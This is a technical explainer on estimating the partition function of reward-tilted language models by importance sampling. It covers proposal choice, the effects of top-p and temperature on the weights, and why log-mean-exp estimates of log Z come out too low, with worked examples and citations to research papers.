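# Estimating the partition function of reward-tilted language models by importance sampling

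## What is the partition function of a reward-tilted language model, and what is it needed for?

A reward-tilted language model is made from an ordinary one by multiplying the probability of each possible response by the exponential of a score for that response, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities sum to one. That sum is the partition function, Z. The name comes from statistical physics, where a sum of the same form normalises the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model, so researchers estimate it from samples.

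### From the base model to the target

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over token sequences, which is how *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) introduces it. One can sample a response from this distribution token by token, or compute the probability of any response, including one the model did not generate. The base model, π0, is the language model before tilting, and π0(y|x) is its probability of giving response y to prompt x.

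A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores a complete response. It can come from a model trained on human preferences, from a second language model acting as judge, or from a program that checks an answer: Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, give a mathematical solution 1 if a checker verifies it and 0 if not. The reward-tilted distribution, or target, is then

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)).

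The sum runs over all possible responses to a single prompt x. With tilt strength β, raising a response's reward by one point multiplies its probability relative to any other response by e^β, and setting β = 0 gives back the base model. Z is also the average of exp(β r) over responses drawn from the base model, which is why sampling can estimate it.

Suppose a model could give only three responses to some prompt.

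| Response | Base probability | Reward | Product at β = 2 | Target at β = 2 | Product at β = 5 | Target at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.426 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.315 | 13.36 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.259 | 220.26 | 0.939 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.11 | 1 | Z = 234.5 | 1 |

At the stronger tilt, a response that the base model gives 1% of the time accounts for 94% of Z. A sample of twenty draws from the base model would miss this response about 80% of the time, which illustrates most of the difficulty in estimating Z.

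Because Z ranges over many orders of magnitude, people work with its natural logarithm, log Z, which is measured in nats. Adding one nat to log Z multiplies Z by e, about 2.72. In the example, log Z is 0.75 nats at β = 2 and 5.46 nats at β = 5. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups responses with equal rewards to derive that, as β grows, log Z approaches β times the highest reward plus a constant, with an error that shrinks exponentially. The constant is the logarithm of the base model's total probability of giving a top-scoring response. In the example, this approximation gives 5 × 2 + log 0.01 = 5.39 nats at β = 5, close to the true 5.46.

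Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt adds βc to log Z but does not change the target distribution. A value of log Z is therefore meaningful only together with the exact reward used to define it.

Papers differ on whether they multiply or divide the reward by the tilt parameter. Wang and colleagues multiply it by β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write r/β, and Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, write r/τ. Wang and colleagues use β = 15 in their experiments, which is equivalent to about 0.067 in the other two notations. Every formula below uses β as a multiplier, so a larger β means a stronger tilt.

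### The best trade-off between reward and distance

The exponential form of the tilt comes from solving a problem that arises in training language models on human feedback. Developers want a policy, meaning a trainable language model π, that earns high reward while staying close to the base model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for staying close. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained only to maximize reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

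The usual measure of distance between distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)], which is the average log-ratio over draws from p. It is measured in nats and is zero if p and q agree and positive otherwise. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. The training objective is then expected reward minus (1/β)·KL(π‖π0).

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove in a few lines that the target maximises this objective. Taking logarithms in the definition of the target gives β r = log Z + log(π\*/π0). Substituting this for the reward, for any policy π,

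E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π0)
= (1/β)·E_π[β r − log(π/π0)]
= (1/β)·E_π[log Z + log(π\*/π)]
= (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖π\*).

Only the last term depends on the policy. With its minus sign, that term is at most zero, and it equals zero exactly when π = π\*. The objective's maximum is therefore (1/β)·log Z, and only π\* reaches it. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same maximum in the notation that divides the reward by β, where it is β·log Z.

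In the three-response example at β = 2, the ceiling is 0.37. The base model scores 0.11, which is its average reward. A policy that always gave the best response, C, would get a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the base model would be log 100 = 4.6 nats, so it would score 2 − 4.6/2 = −0.3. Any policy falls short of the ceiling by KL(π‖π\*)/β. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this gap to measure regret when a developer optimises against a cheap judge instead of the true reward.

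The same number, (1/β)·log Z, is also the reward at which tilting leaves a response's probability unchanged. Since π\*/π0 = exp(β r − log Z), tilting raises the probability of responses with rewards above this threshold and lowers the rest. At β = 2 the threshold is 0.37, so the probability of response B, which has reward 1, rises from 0.09 to 0.315. At β = 5 the threshold is 1.09, so B's probability falls from 0.09 to 0.057, even though its reward is far higher than that of a typical response from the base model.

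### When the reward is a pass or a fail

Z is easiest to interpret when a filter replaces the exponential. Responses that pass keep their base probability, and the rest get zero. Z is then the sum of the passing responses' base probabilities, which is the base model's pass rate p. *ThinkSafe* (2026) writes the acceptance probability of a safety filter as this kind of sum. The target distribution is the base model conditioned on passing. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train towards such a target for reasoning problems, removing incorrect answers and preserving the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

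Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that here one can sample the target exactly by drawing from the base model and discarding the responses that fail. Each accepted response takes 1/p draws on average. Every passing response is 1/p times as probable under the target as under the base model, so KL(π\*‖π0) is log(1/p). If the pass rate p is one in a thousand, the KL is 6.9 nats.

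An exponential tilt with rewards of 0 and 1 is a softer version of the filter, with Z = 1 − p + p·e^β, where p is the base model's probability of passing. Xu and colleagues show that the probability ratio of a passing response tends to 1/p as β grows. The β needed to get close to this limit depends on the prompt. At β = 15, e^β is about 3.3 million. If the base model passes once in a thousand attempts, the target passes 99.97% of the time, but if the base model passes once in ten million, the target still fails about three times in four.

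The same interpretation works for graded rewards. Zhao and colleagues divide the factor that multiplies the base probability by its largest value, so that it never exceeds one, and treat the result as the probability of some event given the response. Z divided by the same value is then the overall probability of the event. They warn that this reinterpretation does not make sampling easier in general, since one would have to know the largest value first. Korbak similarly views alignment as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

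### Why nobody can carry out the sum

The number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. The small transformers that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10^468 sequences of 100 tokens. With this many sequences, computing Z exactly is often infeasible, as *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) states.

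The base model is a distribution over the same enormous set of responses, yet it is easy to normalise one token at a time, with a sum over the vocabulary at each step. The number of responses alone therefore does not explain why the partition function is hard to compute. The tilted model cannot be normalised this way because the reward is defined only for a finished response, so the target's probability for a first token depends on the rewards of every response that could begin with it. Zhao and colleagues identify this sum over continuations as the intractable step.

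In the toy model of *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), each token depends only on the one before it, and the total reward is a sum of rewards for adjacent pairs of tokens. The partition function can then be computed by putting the probability of each pair times the exponential of β times its reward into a matrix, and multiplying by that matrix once per token. For vocabulary size V and length m, this takes on the order of m·V² multiplications instead of a sum with V^m terms. This method does not work for modern language models, because they condition each token on all the preceding text, and reward models and answer checkers evaluate the response as a whole.

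Each prompt has its own Z, since both the base probabilities and the rewards change with the question. For a filter, log Z is −0.1 on a problem the base model solves nine times in ten and −9.2 on one it solves once in ten thousand. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate Z separately for every prompt in their training set. They can do this before training starts because Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained. In policy mirror descent, which Xu and colleagues analyse, each round of training uses the latest policy as its new base model, so every prompt's Z changes each round and the estimates can't all be made before training.

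### Tasks that need Z and tasks that avoid it

Some training methods fit the target by regression. At the target, log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) equals β r(x,y) − log Z(x) for every response, so one can train a policy by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides. The trajectory-balance loss that Wang and colleagues use has this form. It requires a value for log Z, which can be estimated, learned or replaced by a stand-in such as the mean reward.

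Z is also necessary for measuring how far a policy has come. The divergence of the policy from the target is

KL(π‖π\*) = E_π[log(π/π0) − β r] + log Z.

Sampling from the policy gives the first term of KL(π‖π\*). Without log Z, we can still tell which of two policies is closer to the target on a given prompt, because log Z is the same for both, but we can't tell whether the closer one is 0.1 or 50 nats away. Zhao and colleagues emphasize the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π\*‖π), which also contains log Z and requires samples from the target. It is large when a policy has stopped producing some kinds of response that the target includes, a failure that KL(π‖π\*) can miss.

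The probability of a rare behaviour is itself the partition function of a filter that passes only that behaviour. Wu and Hilton consider the case where this probability is far below 1/n and only n samples can be drawn. The sample average is then almost always zero, whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. In their setup the inputs are random and the models respond deterministically, but the sum has the same form. They tried to estimate probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 on one-, two- and four-layer transformers with 2^16 (about 65,000) model calls, and checked the answers against 2^32 random samples. Importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the behaviour is common and corrects for the change with weights, did better than plain sampling.

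Other tasks don't need Z. The best known is direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, who say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation. It learns from pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, and it assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Solving the definition of the target for the reward gives r = (1/β)·[log(π\*/π0) + log Z]. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that with only one rated response per prompt, log Z stays in the loss and has to be learned.

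Averages under the target can also be estimated without Z. To estimate the mean length of the target's responses, one can sample responses from another model and weight each by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the other model. The estimate is the weighted sum of the lengths divided by the sum of the weights. Z scales every weight by the same factor, so it cancels. These self-normalised averages have some bias in finite samples, and they can be badly wrong if the other model rarely produces responses that are likely under the target.

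## How is it estimated from samples, and which model should supply them?

One can rewrite the sum that defines Z as an average and estimate the average from samples. The model that supplies the samples is the proposal, q. It can be the base model, the policy or some third model. Each sampled response gets an importance weight,

w(y) = π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)) / q(y|x),

which is the response's term in the sum divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate, Ẑ, is the plain average of the weights of n samples. Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling: if the proposal gives one response ten times as often as another, each appearance counts a tenth as much.

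### The mean and the variance of the estimate

The average weight under the proposal is

E_q[w] = Σ_y q(y|x)·w(y) = Σ_y π0(y|x)·exp(β r(x,y)) = Z.

The proposal cancels in the expectation, so Ẑ is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions for any proposal and any number of samples. A single estimate can still be inaccurate, and the logarithm of Ẑ is too low on average.

If the samples are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n:

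Var(Ẑ) = Var_q(w)/n = Z²·CV²/n.

Here CV², the relative variance, is the variance of the weights divided by Z². The typical error of Ẑ as a fraction of Z is therefore √(CV²/n). For a fixed n, this error depends only on how much the weights vary, relative to Z, under the chosen proposal.

Since π0·exp(β r) equals Z·π\*, the weight is also Z·π\*/q. As Zhao and colleagues point out, if the proposal q equals the target π\*, every weight is exactly Z and the variance is zero. A single sample would then be enough. We can't use this to find Z, because anyone who could compute the target's probabilities would already know Z. But it shows that a good proposal should resemble the target, not merely produce high rewards.

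Substituting Z·π\*/q into the variance gives CV² = Σ_y π\*(y|x)²/q(y|x) − 1. Responses the proposal samples too rarely increase CV² far more than responses it samples too often. If a proposal spends half its samples on responses that have almost no probability under the target, and otherwise matches the target, CV² is only 1. But if a response has probability 0.3 under the target and 0.0003 under the proposal, that response alone adds 300 to CV².

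### Computing it from log-probabilities

The probability of a long response is too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. A response of 2,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 nats per token has probability e^−1000, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. One therefore works with logarithms throughout:

log w_i = log π0(y_i|x) − log q(y_i|x) + β r(x,y_i),

log Ẑ = M + log Σ_i exp(log w_i − M) − log n, where M is the largest of the log w_i.

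Subtracting M makes the largest term in the sum exactly 1, so it can't overflow, and any term that rounds to zero is too small to matter. For example, three base-model samples with rewards 8, 9 and 10 at β = 15 have log-weights of 120, 135 and 150. Exponentiating any of these directly would overflow in single precision, which has a limit of about e^88, but the formula gives 150 + log(1.0000003) − log 3 = 148.90. The two smaller weights contribute almost nothing here, so the estimate is approximately the largest log-weight minus log n.

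The log-probabilities must be summed over all the tokens of the response, including the one that ends it. Wang and colleagues mention that some training code divides the log-ratio by the length of the response, and weights computed that way no longer average to Z. Small errors also add up across tokens. If the software that scores the responses is consistently off by 0.001 nats per token, the weight of a 2,000-token response is off by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

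### Three proposals for one target

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With β = log 10, about 2.3, their tilts exp(β r) are 1, 10 and 100. Multiplying each base probability by its tilt gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which sum to Z = 2.8. Dividing each product by Z gives target probabilities of about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36.

| Proposal | Probabilities of A, B, C | Weights of A, B, C | CV² | Typical relative error, 100 samples | Chance that 100 samples miss C |
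|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1, 10, 100 | 13 | 36% | 37% |
| Policy near the target | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.25, 3, 3.33 | 0.03 | 1.7% | under 10^−15 |
| Policy that has nearly dropped C | 0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001 | 1.8, 1.8004, 10,000 | 1,275 | 357% | 99% |

The policy near the target does very well, with weights all close to 2.8. The policy that has nearly dropped C does about a hundred times worse than the base model, and its failure is hard to see. In 99 batches out of 100, C does not appear, all the weights agree to within 0.02%, and the estimate is 1.8, which is 36% too low. In most of the remaining batches, C appears once and the estimate jumps to about 102. These rare jumps make the estimate unbiased, but someone who draws one batch will almost certainly see weights tightly clustered around the wrong value.

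The usual training objective would not reveal the problem with this policy either, because it averages over the policy's own samples, which rarely include C. The policy's divergence from the target, KL(π‖π\*), is 0.44 nats, compared with 0.78 for the base model, so training has improved it by that measure.

### Sampling from the base model or from a stronger one

With the base model as proposal, π0 cancels from the weight and leaves exp(β r), so the estimate requires only rewards, not log-probabilities. The same samples can be reused for every value of β, because changing β only changes the exponent.

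Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, wanted a language model whose outputs have chosen proportions of certain features, for instance where every text is about sports and half mention a female character. Their target multiplies the base model's probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of the features. To find the coefficients in that sum, they drew one large batch from the base model, wrote each sample's importance weight as a function of the coefficients, and adjusted the coefficients until the weighted averages of the features matched the chosen proportions. They could reuse the same batch each time the coefficients changed.

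High-reward responses may be rare in samples from the base model, which makes the estimate less reliable. With a pass-or-fail filter, responses that pass have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. If the pass rate is p, the CV² of the weights is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when half the responses pass and 999 when one in a thousand does. On hard reasoning problems, where the base model seldom finds a correct answer, Wang and colleagues therefore draw samples from a stronger model.

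A stronger model gives more correct answers, but not necessarily the ones that contribute most to Z, because each correct answer counts in proportion to its probability under the base model. Suppose the outside model writes solutions of 1,000 tokens, and the base model's log-probability per token is on average 0.2 nats lower than the outside model's. The ratio π0/q is then e^−200. At β = 15, a correct answer adds only 15 to the log-weight, bringing it to −185. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so log Z is at least 0, and an estimate of log Z from such samples is too low by at least 185 nats. The estimate of Z is still unbiased, but only because of rare samples that the base model could plausibly have written. A good outside proposal therefore has to solve the problem in roughly the way the base model would.

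The weight is also harder to compute if the outside model uses a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The weight must compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same output, but models with different vocabularies assign probabilities to different token sequences. We can convert the outside model's text into the base model's tokens, but q(y|x) is then the outside model's total probability of producing that text, summed over every way of splitting it into the outside model's tokens. Using only the sampled split makes q too small and the weight too large.

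### The policy as proposal, 2019 to 2022

A policy in training supplies samples anyway, and if training works, these samples come to resemble the target. A line of work called distributional policy gradients built on this. It began with Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. They trained the policy to minimise its cross-entropy from the target, which has the same minimum as KL(π\*‖π). The direction of each update is

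(1/Z)·E_q[w(y)·∇ log π(y)],

so every sampled response becomes more probable in proportion to its importance weight. There were no prompts in these experiments and therefore only one Z. Since 1/Z multiplies every update by the same number, they absorbed it into the learning rate and trained without an estimate.

Their first attempts drew samples from the live policy and had trouble converging, which they attributed partly to the constantly changing proposal. Sampling worked much better from a frozen copy of the policy, which they replaced only when the current policy scored better on validation data. They tested this on a small problem with random strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a given pattern. They estimated Z by importance sampling only after training, to compute the target's cross-entropy on test data, and found that the trained policy's cross-entropy was very close to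 it.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. Their frozen copy, q, started as the base model, and they replaced it with the current policy, π, whenever π was closer than q to the target π\*, as measured by KL(π\*‖·). Like the comparison in the opposite direction, this one does not require Z, because the difference between the two divergences is (1/Z)·E_q[w·log(q/π)], whose sign does not depend on Z. They also reported the divergence itself, which does require Z.

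Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended the method to translation, summarisation and code generation. Z can't be left out of training in these tasks because every input has its own partition function. Dividing by the right Z makes the weights for each prompt average 1, so all prompts have equal influence on the policy. With one constant for all of them, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 would have a hundred times as much influence as one with a pass rate of 0.005. Korbak and colleagues therefore drew a batch of samples from the current policy for each prompt, averaged their importance weights to estimate that prompt's Z, and divided each update by the estimate plus a small constant.

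Their translation experiment trained T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to write number words as digits when translating English into French, so that "two" becomes "2" and not "deux". Before training, 0.6% of its translations did this. Training with a separate estimate of Z for each sentence raised the share to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality. Training with a single running average instead did far worse, as one would expect from its biased gradients.

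Such estimates are poor at the start of training. At a pass rate of 0.6%, a batch of twenty translations has an 89% chance of containing none that pass. The estimate of Z and all the weights are then zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. As the policy improves, more of its samples pass and the estimates get better.

Using the same samples for the weights and for Z also has a drawback. With one sample per prompt, the weight divided by the estimate is 1 whatever the reward (ignoring the small constant), so the policy learns nothing. The batch has to be large enough for its samples to differ.

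### Responses that the proposal cannot give

The proof that Ẑ is unbiased requires only that the proposal give positive probability to every response that has positive probability under the target (the support condition). If the proposal misses some of these responses and can produce only those in a set S, the sum in the proof covers only S, and the expected weight is Z times the target's probability of S. Taking more samples brings the estimate closer to this smaller number, not to Z.

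The base model always satisfies the condition, because any response with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the target. Any other standard language model that uses the same tokens satisfies it too, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. But the settings used to generate text can break the condition.

At each step, top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach p, and discards the rest. If A, B and C are single tokens and p = 0.95, top-p sampling from the base model keeps A and B, which together have probability 0.99, and never produces C. Weights computed with the correct truncated probabilities then average 1.8 instead of 2.8.

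The loss grows with response length. For example, when β is zero, Z is exactly 1. If truncation discards 1% of the base model's probability at every step, then after 500 tokens the responses that remain possible have a total probability of 0.99^500, or 0.66%, under the base model. The average weight is then 0.0066 instead of 1, and its logarithm is about 5 nats too low.

Temperature can bias the estimate in a different way. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already probable. No response becomes impossible, and the estimate stays unbiased if the weights use the probabilities from which the samples were actually drawn. At T = 0.6, the base model's probabilities of A, B and C become 0.978, 0.021 and 0.0005. If the samples are drawn from these probabilities but scored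 at temperature 1, their weights are 1, 10 and 100, which average 1.24 instead of 2.8.

Scoring at the wrong temperature can also make the estimate too large. It multiplies each weight by the ratio of the proposal's probability at the sampling temperature to its probability at the scoring temperature. If the target favours responses to which the proposal already assigns high probability, this ratio tends to exceed 1. If the ratio is 1.05 per token, the weight of a 500-token response is about e^24 times too large.

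With correct scoring, a low temperature still makes the base model a worse proposal in this example, because it samples C even less often, raising CV² from 13 to about 240. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers CV² to 1.3. This improvement may not carry over to long responses, where a high temperature raises the chance of unlikely tokens at every step, including many that earn no reward.

Temperature and top-p settings are standard in practice. Wang and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, then recompute the log-probabilities under both models. Top-p sampling violates the support condition that their proof of unbiasedness requires, and the recomputed probabilities match the sampling distribution only if they account for both temperature and top-p. Korbak and colleagues avoided the problem in their translation and summarisation training by drawing every token from the policy's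 unmodified probabilities.

Sampling from the base model with top-p or a lower temperature, and weighting the samples by exp(β r), gives a valid estimate of the modified base model's partition function, which is 1.82 in the top-p example. This is the right constant if training also treats the modified model as its base model, but the wrong one if training uses the original probabilities.

### A case where plain sampling is enough

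The sampling model can safely exclude responses that have no probability under the target. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter of this kind. The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, but a tokenizer always produces the same split, called the canonical one. A model trained on canonical sequences still gives some probability to the others. Conditioning the model on canonical sequences gives a pass-or-fail target, and Z is the probability that the model's output is canonical.

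Conditioning lowers the model's average loss on canonical text by exactly −log Z. For three GPT-2 and three Llama models, on two collections of text, the reported losses fall by 0.8 to 2.0 bits per string, which puts Z between about 0.25 and 0.57. With the base model as proposal, CV² would be between 0.7 and 3, and 2,000 samples would give Z to within about 2 to 4%, so plain sampling would have been good enough.

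Vieira and colleagues drew their 2,000 samples from a different proposal, which at each step removes the tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The weight of a response is the product, over all steps, of the probability that remained before rescaling. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so the average of w² cannot exceed the average of w, which is Z. CV² is therefore at most (1 − Z)/Z, the value for the base model, so the masked proposal is never worse than sampling from the base model.

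Masking works here, where top-p fails, because the sequences it removes contribute nothing to Z. However, it requires an accurate test for which sequences to remove. Vieira and colleagues used a fast test that ignored one step of real tokenizers, and it sometimes rejected canonical sequences, such as certain pairs of line breaks. They note that the test can safely accept a sequence by mistake but not reject one, so they added exceptions for token pairs it had misjudged on a body of canonical text.

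Z also depends on string length. The estimates for the Llama models levelled off after 256 tokens, but those for GPT-2 were still falling at 1,024 tokens, where Vieira and colleagues cut the strings off. Z for full-length GPT-2 strings is therefore probably much smaller than estimated, which would make plain sampling correspondingly less efficient.

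## Why does the estimate of its logarithm come out too low?

The average weight Ẑ equals Z on average, but log Ẑ is on average lower than log Z. Suppose that Z is 2 and that a batch of samples gives an estimate of either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The estimates average 2, but their logarithms, 0 and 1.10, average 0.55, which is less than log 2, or 0.69. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so overestimating Z by some amount raises log Ẑ less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it.

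The standard estimate of log Z is log Ẑ. It is called the log-mean-exp estimate because it is the logarithm of the mean of the exponentiated log-weights.

### The proof

The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so it never rises above any of its tangent lines. The tangent at Z gives, for every positive x,

log x ≤ log Z + (x − Z)/Z.

If we substitute Ẑ for x and average over all possible batches, the last term becomes zero because Ẑ is unbiased, which leaves E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z. The two sides are equal only if Ẑ never varies. This bound is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any number of samples and any proposal that makes Ẑ unbiased.

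A hard filter is the extreme case. If the pass rate is p < 1, all n samples from the base model fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Ẑ is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the expected logarithm is minus infinity for every n. With an exponential tilt and finite rewards, every weight is positive, so Ẑ cannot be zero.

### The size of the bias

Write δ = (Ẑ − Z)/Z for the relative error of the estimate. Then

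log Ẑ = log Z + log(1 + δ) = log Z + δ − δ²/2 + δ³/3 − …

The average of δ is zero and the average of δ² is CV²/n, so

E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − CV²/(2n).

Wang and colleagues derive this formula for reward-tilted language models. Where it holds, doubling the number of samples halves the bias.

When CV²/n is small, the bias in log Ẑ is smaller than the noise, which is typically about √(CV²/n). If CV²/n is 0.1, the noise is about 0.32 nats and the bias is 0.05, so the bias hardly matters for a single prompt. Averaging over a thousand such prompts reduces the noise to 0.01 nats, but the bias stays at 0.05 because it has the same sign for every prompt.

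The series for log(1 + δ) converges only if δ lies between −1 and 1, so Ẑ has to stay below 2Z. Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020) point out in *SUMO* that Nowozin (2018) relied on such a condition in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations* without stating it. They add that the condition will hold once n is large enough, provided the moments of the weights exist. It often fails with few samples and a strong tilt.

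### A pass-or-fail example

Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 10. Then e^β is 22,026, and

Z = 0.99 + 0.01 × 22,026 = 221.3, so log Z = 5.40.

With the base model as proposal, a wrong answer has weight 1 and a correct one has weight 22,026. The relative variance CV² is 98.

A batch of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight weights are then 1, so the estimate of log Z is 0. With one correct answer, the average weight is 2,754 and the estimate is 7.92. With two, the estimate is 8.61. The true value is 5.40, but no batch of eight can give an estimate between 0 and 7.92. Because most batches give 0, the expected estimate is only 0.61.

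| Samples from the base model | Chance of no correct answer | Expected estimate of log Z | True bias | CV²/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.10 | 5.30 | 49.1 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.61 | 4.79 | 6.13 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.64 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.35 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

At n = 8 the formula gives a bias of 6.1 nats, which is impossible. No weight is below 1, so the estimated logarithm cannot be negative and the bias cannot exceed 5.40 nats. At n = 100 the formula gives less than a third of the true bias. The bias there comes mainly from the 37% of batches with no correct answer, whose estimates are each 5.40 nats too low, and a formula based only on the variance does not capture this. At n = 1,000 a batch contains ten correct answers on average, and the formula is accurate to within about 10%.

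Wang and colleagues use eight samples per prompt with β = 15, although they draw them from a stronger model. If they drew the samples from a base model that solved the problem 1% of the time, log Z would be 10.4, but its estimate would be 0 in 92% of batches.

### The typical estimate and the expected logarithm

In this example, most batches also underestimate Z itself. At n = 8, 92% of batches give Ẑ = 1, while the true value is 221. The other 8% give estimates of 2,754 or higher and account for more than 99% of the average.

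Jensen's inequality always holds, and it implies that the expected logarithm of the estimate is at most log Z. Whether the typical estimate of Z is too low is a separate question, which depends on the shape of the distribution of the weights. At n = 100, the median batch contains one correct answer and its estimate is exactly Z, yet the expected logarithm is 1.76 nats too low. On an easy problem that the base model solves 90% of the time, a single sample usually gives a weight of 22,026, which is above the true Z of 19,824, but the expected logarithm is still too low, at 9.0 against 9.9. For reward-tilted models on hard prompts, the typical estimate and the expected logarithm both tend to be too low, because a few rare responses with large weights account for most of Z.

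Large overestimates, by contrast, are rare for any distribution of weights. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity with mean Z exceeds a·Z with probability at most 1/a. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, use it to show that

P(log Ẑ > log Z + b) ≤ e^−b.

The chance of overestimating log Z by more than 3 nats is therefore at most 5%. In the eight-sample example, the estimate is at least 2.5 nats too high in 7.7% of batches, close to the inequality's limit of 8.0%. No such limit applies to underestimates. Burda and colleagues also show that the average distance of log Ẑ from its mean is at most 2 nats plus twice the bias. Estimates that vary by much more than 2 nats from batch to batch must therefore be badly biased, but estimates that agree closely can be biased too.

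Physicists encounter the same bias when they estimate free energies. Free energy is −kT·log Z, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In one standard method, experimenters pull a molecule from one state to another many times, measure the work W in each run, and average exp(−W/kT). The free-energy difference between the states is −kT times the logarithm of this average. Runs that take unusually little work contribute most to the average, but a small set of runs usually misses them. The logarithm then comes out too low, so the estimated free-energy difference comes out too high because of the minus sign.

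### Why more samples raise the estimate

Burda and colleagues used the same log-mean-exp estimate as for log Z in generative models of images, where the probability of an image is a sum over all values of the hidden variables that produce it. They proved that the expected estimate never falls as n grows, and that it converges to the true log probability if the weights are bounded. With the base model as proposal, any reward with an upper limit gives bounded weights.

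In expectation, the estimate from n samples is at least as high as the estimate from n − 1. The proof compares a batch of n samples with the n smaller batches made by leaving out one sample at a time. The full batch's average weight is the mean of the smaller batches' average weights, so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is at least the mean of their logarithms. Each smaller batch is an ordinary batch of n − 1 samples, so that mean has the same expectation as the estimate from n − 1 samples.

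It is therefore better to pool samples before taking the logarithm. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose we split 1,000 samples into 125 batches of eight, compute log Ẑ for each batch and average the results. The expected value of this average is 0.61. Averaging all 1,000 weights before taking the logarithm gives 5.35.

### The mean-log estimate

One can also take the logarithm of each weight first and then average. This mean-log estimate is (1/n)·Σ log w_i. Since w = Z·π\*/q, its expectation is

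E_q[log w] = log Z − E_q[log(q/π\*)] = log Z − KL(q‖π\*).

The expected mean-log estimate is too low by exactly KL(q‖π\*), whatever the sample size n. With one sample the two estimates coincide, and Burda and colleagues give the same expression for that case. In the pass-or-fail example, the expected mean-log estimate is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, which is 5.30 nats below the true value of 5.40. With 1,000 samples its standard error is about 0.03, so the error bar would fall far short of the true value.

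Wang and colleagues recommend against the mean-log estimate for this reason. They approximate its bias by CV²/2 and conclude that log-mean-exp reduces the second-order bias by a factor of n. The approximation works if the proposal is close to the target. For the earlier three-response policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, CV²/2 is 0.0139 and the exact bias is 0.0145. In the pass-or-fail example, CV²/2 is 49 but the exact bias is 5.30, and using log-mean-exp with eight samples reduces it only to 4.79, instead of by the predicted factor of eight.

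Log-mean-exp does much better than the mean log-weight when the proposal produces many useless samples along with enough good ones. Suppose a fifth of the samples follow the target and the rest have weights of only e^−50 times Z. The mean-log estimate is then about 40 nats too low, because four fifths of the samples have log-weights 50 nats below log Z. The CV² of the weights is only 4, so log-mean-exp with 50 samples has a bias of about 0.04 nats. Burda and colleagues had a similar case in mind when they argued that a proposal with only 20% of its samples in the important region may be good enough, and that the one-sample objective penalises it too harshly.

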